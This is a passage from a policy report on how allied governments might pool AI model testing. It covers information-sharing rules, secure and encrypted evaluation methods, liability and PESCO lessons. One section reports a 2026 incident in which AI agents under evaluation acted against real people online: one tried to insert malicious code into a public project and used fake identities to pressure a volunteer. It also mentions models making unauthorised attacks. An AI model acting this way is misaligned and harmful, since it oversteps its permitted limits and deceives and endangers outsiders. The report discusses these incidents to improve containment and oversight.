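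Easier exchange has not yet produced much equipment. In *AUKUS Turns Five*, Edel (2026) writes that the partnership has built a framework for deterrence but has yet to prove that it works. ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026) credits Pillar 2 with important mechanisms for cooperation but expects people to judge it by its results.

The exemption's design would suit an AI pool. Members could agree on a list of approved institutes and a short list of excluded subjects, then exchange everything else without seeking permission each time. The licence deadlines would be too long, because a decision could take 45 days and a developer may release a model within four weeks of giving testers access.

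AUKUS also does not guarantee its members access to American AI models. The ITAR exemption did not protect Britain or Australia from the June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the order came from the Commerce Department, which runs a separate set of export controls. A pool would need exemptions from both sets of rules if its tests involved both commercial models and controlled weapons information.

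### Sorting information by sensitivity

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes two questions for deciding what the British and American institutes should give the Network. Would a leak help someone build more capable AI or endanger national security? Does the information include a company's sensitive property? If both answers are no, the institutes should share the information. If either is yes, they should keep it from the Network for now, though they might give it to a trusted ally. They should decide unclear cases individually.

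| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| "No Brainers", to share by default | Evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute |
| "Gray Area", to decide case by case | Detailed test methods, forecasts of AI abilities, unfinished research, test results shared after a model's release |
| "High Trust", to keep from the wider Network | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, model parameters, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

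The levels are useful because they account for changes in sensitivity over time. A test result moves down from "High Trust" to "Gray Area" once the model is on sale. A pool could put a review date on each document so that officials do not keep guarding secrets that no longer matter.

However, the most restricted level includes the information allied governments want most. For example, the whole Network would not by default receive a warning that an unreleased model can break into hospital networks, because that is a pre-release test result. Thurnherr partly allows for this by suggesting less detailed versions and bilateral sharing. Thurnherr also acknowledges that the categories are broad. "Detailed test methods" could mean a better way of marking answers or a complete set of test questions about making a virus. The two questions distinguish these cases better than the labels do, because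 a leak of the virus test would clearly endanger national security.

The Canadian institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026 by Canada's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to disclose by default a test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflict of interest. When evaluators have to withhold dangerous questions, they can still explain how they wrote and checked them, and provide harmless invented examples. A partner could then judge much of a biology test's quality without learning dangerous information.

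ISED also distinguishes three audiences. The public should receive enough to understand the result, trusted governments can receive more, and developers may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. A company might therefore learn more about a flaw in its safeguards than an allied government. That is reasonable as long as the government knows how serious the flaw is and when the company expects to fix it.

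Publishing half of a test set and withholding the rest would not protect the test very well, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training. ISED therefore recommends withholding a large proportion of the questions and suggests that the Network's institutes could look after them.

The AI industry's own proposal for biological tests is more cautious. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, based on discussions among the forum's member companies, also has three levels: public, trusted experts only, and private. But it would share information with a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this is safe, whereas the Canadian institute expects evaluators to justify keeping information secret.

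The forum's rule makes sense for instructions that could help someone make a pathogen, because nobody can take them back once they are shared. It is less convincing for information about methods and uncertainty. Companies have a commercial interest in keeping embarrassing results private, and they could use the "high confidence" standard to withhold almost anything. A pool could apply the stricter rule to a short list of subjects, such as biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and the Canadian rule to everything else.

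### Three ways to test together

Members can also limit what they need to share by sending staff to one secure site, running one another's sealed tests, or using encrypted computers that neither side can look inside.

| Arrangement | What partners can keep private | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at one secure site | Documents and test sets that never leave the building | The host's security, and visitors not to misuse what they learn |
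| Sealed test, scores returned | The questions, if the institute running the test does not open them | That the test is sound and the runner did it properly |
| Encrypted joint evaluation | The questions from the developer, and the model from the testers | The chip maker, the software and usually the cloud company |

A secure site lets specialists read logs together and debate how to interpret them. The 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes already provided for staff transfers. The host would have most of the control, since it would run the computers and could send visitors home. The site would also protect documents better than ideas, because testers would remember what they had learned after they left.

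From 2010, Britain ran a site of this kind in Banbury, where security-cleared staff examined confidential source code from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, which paid for the site. The staff found serious flaws, but the site's oversight board warned in 2018 and 2019 that they could not be sure British networks were running the code they had examined. AI testers have a similar problem when a developer changes a model after testing. A secure site does not solve this unless the developer can prove that it released the version they tested.

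A cheaper option is a **sealed test**, in which a government sends an encrypted package of questions and marking software to the institute that has access to the model, and gets back only a score. France's loan of a hacking benchmark to its partners in 2025 was a looser version of this. But if the institute runs the package on the developer's ordinary service, the developer's computers still receive the questions in readable form.

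Returning only a score also hides mistakes, because somebody has to read the logs to notice cheating or bugs like those in the Network's agent exercise. The score may be less precise than it looks. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. A sealed test should therefore return the uncertainty along with the score, and let at least one person trusted by both sides read a sample of the logs.

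**Encrypted evaluation** is meant to protect both the model and the test questions. *Position* (2025) argues that outside testing needs privacy for evaluators as well as developers, and that current methods give evaluators particularly little. It proposes using a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the company running the machine should not be able to read it.

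In the process Trask and colleagues describe, the chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and both sides check it against the software they agreed to use. They approve each other's code, then the developer sends the model and the testers send their questions, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down. If either side wants to hide part of its code, the system can restrict that part to a list of approved functions that cannot send data out.

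The first trial with a government institute took place in 2024. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe how the British institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined tested GPT-2, an old public model, on public biology questions. Once they had loaded the model and questions, the evaluation took less than two hours. Trask and colleagues report that it used only five rows of data. The trial showed that a government and a company could jointly approve a test and run it in an enclave, but it involved no real secrets.

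A pilot published in November 2026 used real secrets. Google supplied a closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, and the industry group MLCommons supplied private questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers, which no model had seen. Singapore's institute ran a separate private test of harmful content relevant to Singapore. Trask and colleagues report that both evaluations worked and that the method added less than 5% to the computing needed. They do not report the model's scores, so the pilot does not show whether an encrypted test gives the same result as an ordinary one. A pool could check this by testing an open-weight model both ways.

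The pilot also required a lot of trust in Google, which owned the model, provided the cloud computers and ran the service that verified the enclave. Some of Google's code was private, and removing it would have taken too much engineering work, so the evaluators could not inspect everything. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The arrangement still protected the questions better than sending them through Google's normal service, but a government with classified questions would probably want someone else to run and verify the computers.

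Even then, someone with physical access to the machine might defeat the protection. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves using equipment costing less than $1,000. Trask and colleagues assume that the cloud company could break the protection only by colluding with the chip maker. TEE.fail suggests that a dishonest operator could sometimes do it alone, so the machines need physical security as well as encryption.

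Beers and Toner wrote in 2025 that researchers had solved the fundamental problems and that testing the largest models mainly required engineering. But the 2026 pilot used a small model on a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many chips working together. The pilot also tested answers to fixed questions, which are easier to encrypt than hacking tests. In a hacking test, the agent needs a whole simulated network, and testers have to read its logs and adjust their approach several times. Trask and colleagues say that the slowest parts are now legal agreements and code review. If testers had only four weeks, both would have to be done before the model arrived.

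For now, encrypted evaluation looks most useful for fixed sets of secret questions, while a secure site looks most useful for hacking tests and expert red teaming. Sealed tests are good enough for questions that would lose their value if they leaked but would not help anyone build a weapon. None of these methods gives evaluators access unless the developer agrees to take part.

### Britain's testing incident

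A joint site also has to keep the models from doing harm during tests. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

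AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, both of which are common practice in such tests. AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. Some agents also had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible by permitted means, but others misbehaved with correct instructions. AISI acknowledged that it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

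AISI stopped the tests within an hour of discovering the problem. Later that day it disabled all its users' access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It then paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designed tests.

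Other testers have had similar problems. OpenAI describes a case in which the testing company Irregular mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet, and a model broke into a real website that it treated as part of the simulation. In November 2026 the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, which advises testers to practise emergency shutdowns and give agents only temporary passwords. It also warns against relying on instructions or built-in safeguards to contain a model.

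The pause matters as much for a pool as the incident does. If several governments had shared AISI's facility, none of them could have run its highest-risk hacking tests for about two months. A second site with its own network would let some of that work continue, unless it had the same fault.

### Who would answer for harm in a joint facility

AISI made all the important decisions in the British incident, so it was clear who had to explain them. In a joint facility, a task written by Canada might run on British computers, with an Australian on duty and a model supplied by an American company. If an agent damaged a business in Denmark, each party could reasonably blame another. The business might also struggle to sue, because courts often cannot hear claims against foreign governments.

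Under NATO's 1951 Status of Forces Agreement, someone harmed by visiting allied forces on official duty can claim from the host country, which settles the case under its own law and then recovers part of the money. If one visiting country was responsible, it pays 75% and the host 25%. If several countries were responsible, they share the cost equally, except that a host that was not at fault pays half as much as each of the others. If two visiting countries caused €1 million of damage, for example, each would pay €400,000 and the host €200,000. The countries involved split the cost the same way if nobody can tell which forces were responsible.

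An AI pool could adopt most of the NATO rules on damage claims. Victims would deal with one government and would not need to find out who wrote the faulty instructions, and the host would have a financial reason to supervise its guests. But the NATO rules cover damage inside the host country, and an AI agent can reach computers anywhere. Each member should therefore accept claims from its own residents, and the host should accept claims from people in countries outside the pool.

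Members would also have to agree on what the developer owes. A company could fairly refuse to pay if testers switched off its safeguards and left the internet connection open. But it should bear some of the cost if it knew the model tended to attack outside targets and failed to tell the testers. The question may come up again, since AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

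Originator control, which requires the supplier of information to approve its disclosure, could make the harm worse by delaying warnings. AISI contacted GitHub, which hosted the software project, and other affected parties. In a joint test of an unreleased model, a strict reading of the secrecy rules might require the developer and several governments to consent before anyone warned a victim. The agreement should give the host's duty officer advance permission to stop a test and to warn anyone in danger without naming the model or revealing the test questions.

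## Starting a pool and judging whether it works

Allied governments could agree on who runs a pool, who pays and how to protect its secrets, and still never test a model together. The EU's Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO) shows that governments may produce little even when their promises are legally binding.

### What PESCO members promised and delivered

EU governments launched PESCO in December 2017, and every member state except Malta now takes part. Each country accepts 20 binding commitments on defence spending, common military standards, forces that can operate together, capability gaps and joint equipment programmes (Hofer and Leuprecht, 2026, *PESCO at the Crossroads*). Members also run joint projects, which any two of them can propose.

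Each government writes a yearly plan explaining how it is meeting the commitments, and all the other members can read it. PESCO's secretariat assesses the plans, the EU's foreign policy chief reports to ministers every year, and members hold a strategic review at the end of each phase. Ministers can suspend a country that breaks its commitments, but they never have. In *X-Ray (or Post-Mortem?) of Permanent Structured Cooperation and Insights for European Cooperation*, Cordet (2026) largely blames these commitments and reporting requirements for governments' declining interest in PESCO.

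Despite all the reporting, it is hard to find out how many of the 83 projects have worked:

| | Hofer and Leuprecht, July 2025 | Cordet, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved their objectives | 4 | 3 |
| Closed without a result | 6 | 6 |
| Closed or closing, in total | 10 | 9 |

Both counts include the same six failures. One was the project to link national test centres, which was the most similar of the 83 to an AI testing pool. Its three members closed it in 2023, five years after launch, and it had produced no results.

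The two counts share only two successes, a medical coordination centre and a prototype robotic ground vehicle. Hofer and Leuprecht also count a platform for sharing information about cyberattacks, but the European Defence Agency's *More PESCO projects enter delivery phase, report shows* (2026) describes it as still moving towards procurement. Cordet counts a project to speed up troop movements across borders, which the secretariat did not expect to be fully operational until 2026.

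Cordet found that 45 other projects had intermediate results, often an agreed list of military requirements, and 35 had produced nothing usable. Many of those 35 are not late, because the typical project plan runs for about seven years and 11 projects started only in 2025. But nearly a third of the projects from 2017 and 2018 had also produced nothing. Hofer and Leuprecht counted at least 13 projects launched in 2023 or earlier that were still in the first stage, where members work out what they want to do.

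The PESCO Secretariat's *PESCO Projects' Progress Report* (2025) is more positive, stating that 52 of 66 ongoing projects had reported some advancement. Both accounts can be true, because a project can advance by drafting a document, which Cordet did not count as a result.

Ministers have also repeatedly asked for more in official reviews. In 2020 they wanted "tangible deliverables by 2025", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Defence cooperation*. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the PESCO Strategic Review* (2024), they asked for fewer commitments, with "clear and measurable goals", and encouraged members to close weak projects. They also wanted new projects to have at least three participants where possible, but the projects launched six months later averaged 2.4.

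PESCO's own account of its first eight years reports that nearly all members kept their promise to raise defence budgets, but that "more effort is needed" on cooperation. Members never reached the older target of spending 35% of their equipment budgets jointly. Russia's invasion of Ukraine would probably have raised defence budgets anyway, so members did best on a commitment they had their own reasons to keep.

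In a 2025 report on the EU's wider plans for moving troops across borders, the European Court of Auditors said that one member state still required 45 days' notice before foreign forces could enter. A figure like that is more useful than a statement that a project is advancing, because anyone can check the following year whether it has fallen.

PESCO also shows the danger of rewarding the wrong thing. The EU pays a larger share of defence research costs when the research is linked to a PESCO project. Cordet found that governments responded by creating "empty shells", projects that existed mainly to collect the extra money. An AI pool that rewarded members for attending exercises could have the same problem, so it should give credit only for finished work.

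### A starting sequence

An AI testing pool could start small and take on more sensitive work only after its members have shown that they can do the easier work:

| Step | What members do | What they must show before going further |
|---|---|---|
| A few members | Three or four governments name the people who will do the testing | Each has freed those people for a fixed number of weeks, and each has run a model itself |
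| One risk | They choose one question, such as whether a model can take over a small company's network | Each government can name a decision that the answer might change |
| An available model | They test an open-weight model together | They finish a joint report within four weeks, and a second team's repeat tests support it |
| A signed rule on results | They agree who sees a result, when, and who may act on it | The rule works in a rehearsal with an invented finding |
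| An unreleased model | They test one model with its developer's consent | Every member has the result before the model's release, and nothing has leaked |

Cordet found that PESCO projects with few participants did no better than large ones, and if anything slightly worse. The countries' desire for the result and the quality of the lead country's proposal mattered more. The case for starting an AI pool with three or four members therefore rests on secrecy and speed. Governments should choose partners that will contribute testers, even if others are closer friends. Estonia is a good model for the lead country. Its PESCO projects have progressed furthest, which Cordet attributes to leading only a few, with clear objectives and efficient management.

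Members should expect the first joint test to go badly. The institutes in the Network's 2024 pilot needed about two months to reconcile their scores on simple tests. If members start with an open-weight model, they can take that long without missing a release date or annoying a developer. If two teams get different results and cannot explain why, they should repeat this step, because they would have less time to resolve the problem with an unreleased model.

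Members would write a better rule on results if they waited until after a joint test, when they know what they disagree about. They could then rehearse it with little effort. For example, the institute coordinating the test could send out an invented finding on a Friday evening that a model can disable a common hospital system. By Saturday morning, members would know whether each government's duty officer had received it and whether a government that wanted to warn its hospitals was free to do so.

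The first unreleased model could come from France or Canada instead of the United States. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere both signed the Paris Call on AI safety in November 2026. If both countries belonged to the pool, it could ask either company for early access without Washington's approval. A mistake would also do less damage, because their models are less capable than the best American ones.

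If this test fails, members can return to open-weight models and try again. After two successful tests, they could add a second risk or another member. They should not add both at once, because if the work slowed down, they would not know which change had caused it.

### Five measures an outsider could check

Researchers disagree about how many PESCO projects have succeeded, partly because public information about them is often missing or unclear. An AI pool should define success in its founding agreement and publish figures that a parliament or audit office can check without seeing secret tests.

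| Measure | What to count | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days from the first member's access to a joint result that every member has | The result arrives after the model's release |
| Duplication | The share of tests that repeat a partner's work unintentionally | The share has not fallen after a year, or has fallen only because members test less |
| Usefulness | Decisions that a result changed | Four joint results in a row change nothing |
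| Agreement | How often two teams get the same outcome on the same task, allowing for chance | Agreement is low, and the logs do not explain why |
| Independence | The share of a practice evaluation that members finish without the largest contributor | They finish less than half, or keep postponing the practice |

These thresholds are starting points, and members should adjust them after the first few tests.

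**Speed.** The British and American institutes set a standard for speed by publishing their first results on Kimi K3 a week after its launch. A pool could beat that by running fewer tests, so each report should list the planned tests that the institutes skipped.

**Duplication.** Suppose five institutes working separately each run 30 tests on a model, but only 60 of the 150 tests are different. Of the 90 repeats, 12 are deliberate checks on another team's work. The other 78, or 52% of all the tests, are unintended duplicates. If the institutes then divide the work and run 80 tests, with the same 60 different ones and 12 deliberate repeats, only 8 are unintended duplicates, or 10%. They should keep the deliberate repeats, which they need to measure whether their results agree.

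**Usefulness.** Before seeing a test result, each government should write down what it plans to do. Otherwise, officials can easily claim later that the test influenced a decision they had already made. A changed decision might be a warning to hospitals, a delayed purchase or a developer's repair, such as OpenAI's fixes to GPT-5 after British testers found weaknesses. A reassuring result may rightly change nothing, so one unchanged decision is not a failure.

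**Agreement.** Simple percentages can mislead here. Suppose two teams run the same 100 tasks and get the same outcome on 84. If each team found that the model solved 90 tasks, they would match on about 82 by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so 84 is barely better than luck. If each found that it solved 50, chance would produce only about 50 matches, and 84 would be a good result. A standard statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

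kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 0 when teams agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The score is about 0.11 in the first case and 0.68 in the second. A pool might investigate anything below 0.6. Models do not always give the same answer twice, so each team should run every task several times and count it as solved only if the model succeeds in at least half of the runs.

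Members should run the practice evaluation without the largest contributor's staff, computers or private tests. The institute that usually leads may be tempted to help when the others get stuck, which would hide the weakness the practice is supposed to reveal.

### Four commitments from 2026

Governments made several promises in 2026 that could lead to a pool. They made few firm commitments, and none came with a published budget or number of staff:

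| Commitment | Operative wording | Staff | Access to models | Firmest promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's work with middle powers, April | Work with other "middle powers" | None | None | Publish best practice in July |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | "explore creating an international institution" | None | Asks companies to provide it | None |
| UK–Canada partnership, 13 October | "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluation activities" | Only exploring | None | Regular exchanges of information |
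| Paris Call, November | Outside testing "where appropriate" | None | Possible, but not guaranteed | Share alerts about serious incidents |

Britain's plan has produced the clearest result, although it looks the vaguest. In April, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, named France, Germany and Canada as possible partners and promised to publish best practice on testing at the institutes' July meeting, Reuters reported. The Network completed its guidance in July. A methods document is a much smaller step than a joint test, but anyone could check that it appeared on time. Kendall also said that working with these countries should not be seen as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States, so Britain may be reluctant to risk its own access to American models to help its partners.

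The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by leaders and ministers from 20 countries and by the European Commission's president, calls for much more: "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". However, it addresses this demand to companies, and no government promises to make testing mandatory by law. It also calls for countries in every region to have access to "trusted evaluation", but does not specify who would provide it.

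Five of the Network's ten members signed at launch: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. Germany, which is not a member, also signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain, France, Japan and the United States had not signed by the next day. Britain and the United States have the most testing experience. Britain may be saving its support for its own plan, since its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during the country's G20 presidency in 2027.

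The Paris Call is the only one of the four that developers signed, so it is the most likely to bring access to models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere joined France, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, among others (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*; Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). But the words "where appropriate" let a company decide that testing is not appropriate, and the agreement sets no deadlines. The French group CeSIA says that the agreement lacks enforcement power. The first sign of progress would be a company naming the institute that will test its next model and the date testing will start.

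The partnership between Britain and Canada is the best candidate for a pool. Both countries have working institutes and belong to the Network and the Five Eyes. But they first announced a partnership in May 2024, and in the Cabinet Office's announcement more than two years later, they still promise only to explore testing together. Their promise of regular exchanges is firmer, but a monthly phone call would satisfy it. The two governments could improve the agreement by adding one sentence that commits them to publishing a joint hacking test of an open-weight model by a particular date.

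None of the four commitments appears to have led to a published joint evaluation by early December 2026, so there is no speed, duplication or agreement to measure yet. No joint result is known to have changed a decision, and there is no shared work that could continue if Britain left. This is disappointing for the partnership that Britain and Canada began in 2024, though it is too early to call the agreements that are only weeks old a failure.

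### Do loose agreements build trust?

The best defence of these agreements is that governments need to trust one another before they share secret tests or unreleased models, and that trust takes time to build. Officials who meet regularly learn which partners are competent and discreet. If Britain had demanded Canada's testers and private test questions at the first meeting, the talks might have ended there.

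The defence record partly supports this. The European Air Transport Command opened 11 years after governments first discussed it. PESCO members often agree on requirements first, then build prototypes and only later buy equipment, so counting only finished projects understates their gains. The European Defence Agency reported in September 2026 that more projects were reaching the buying stage. One was becoming a permanent EU centre for cyber defence, and another had a working network of military supply hubs. A Lithuanian-led team of cyber specialists deployed to help Ukraine in February 2022, although Cordet lists that project as having only intermediate results.

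Trust has sometimes grown faster in AI testing. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models together and did so before the end of the year.

But many loose agreements do not lead to anything deeper. France was unhappy that PESCO had admitted almost everyone, so in 2018 it started the European Intervention Initiative, an informal group meant to build a shared strategic culture. Hofer and Leuprecht write that it has struggled to produce tangible results. PESCO's newer projects have also attracted fewer countries, with an average of 9.1 participants in those from 2017 and 2.4 in those from 2025. Some of the new projects may still gain members, as older ones have, but the decline is not what one would expect if eight years of cooperation had made governments keener to work together.

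Making an agreement legally binding does not seem to solve the problem, since PESCO's commitments are binding and the French initiative's are not. The more successful projects gave people from different countries a job to do together, such as coordinating medical support or responding to a cyberattack. Trust probably comes more from such work than from meetings about future work. The case for loose agreements is therefore convincing when they include a shared task, but much weaker when they only promise further discussion.

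An AI partnership should have a deadline for producing something. Seven years may be reasonable for a warship, but a joint test of an open-weight model takes weeks, so one year is generous. If Britain and Canada have not published a joint evaluation by 13 October 2027, they should either set a date for one or drop the plan. Cordet regards closing a failed project as a sign of honesty, and dropping this one would free both institutes' testers to work with other partners.
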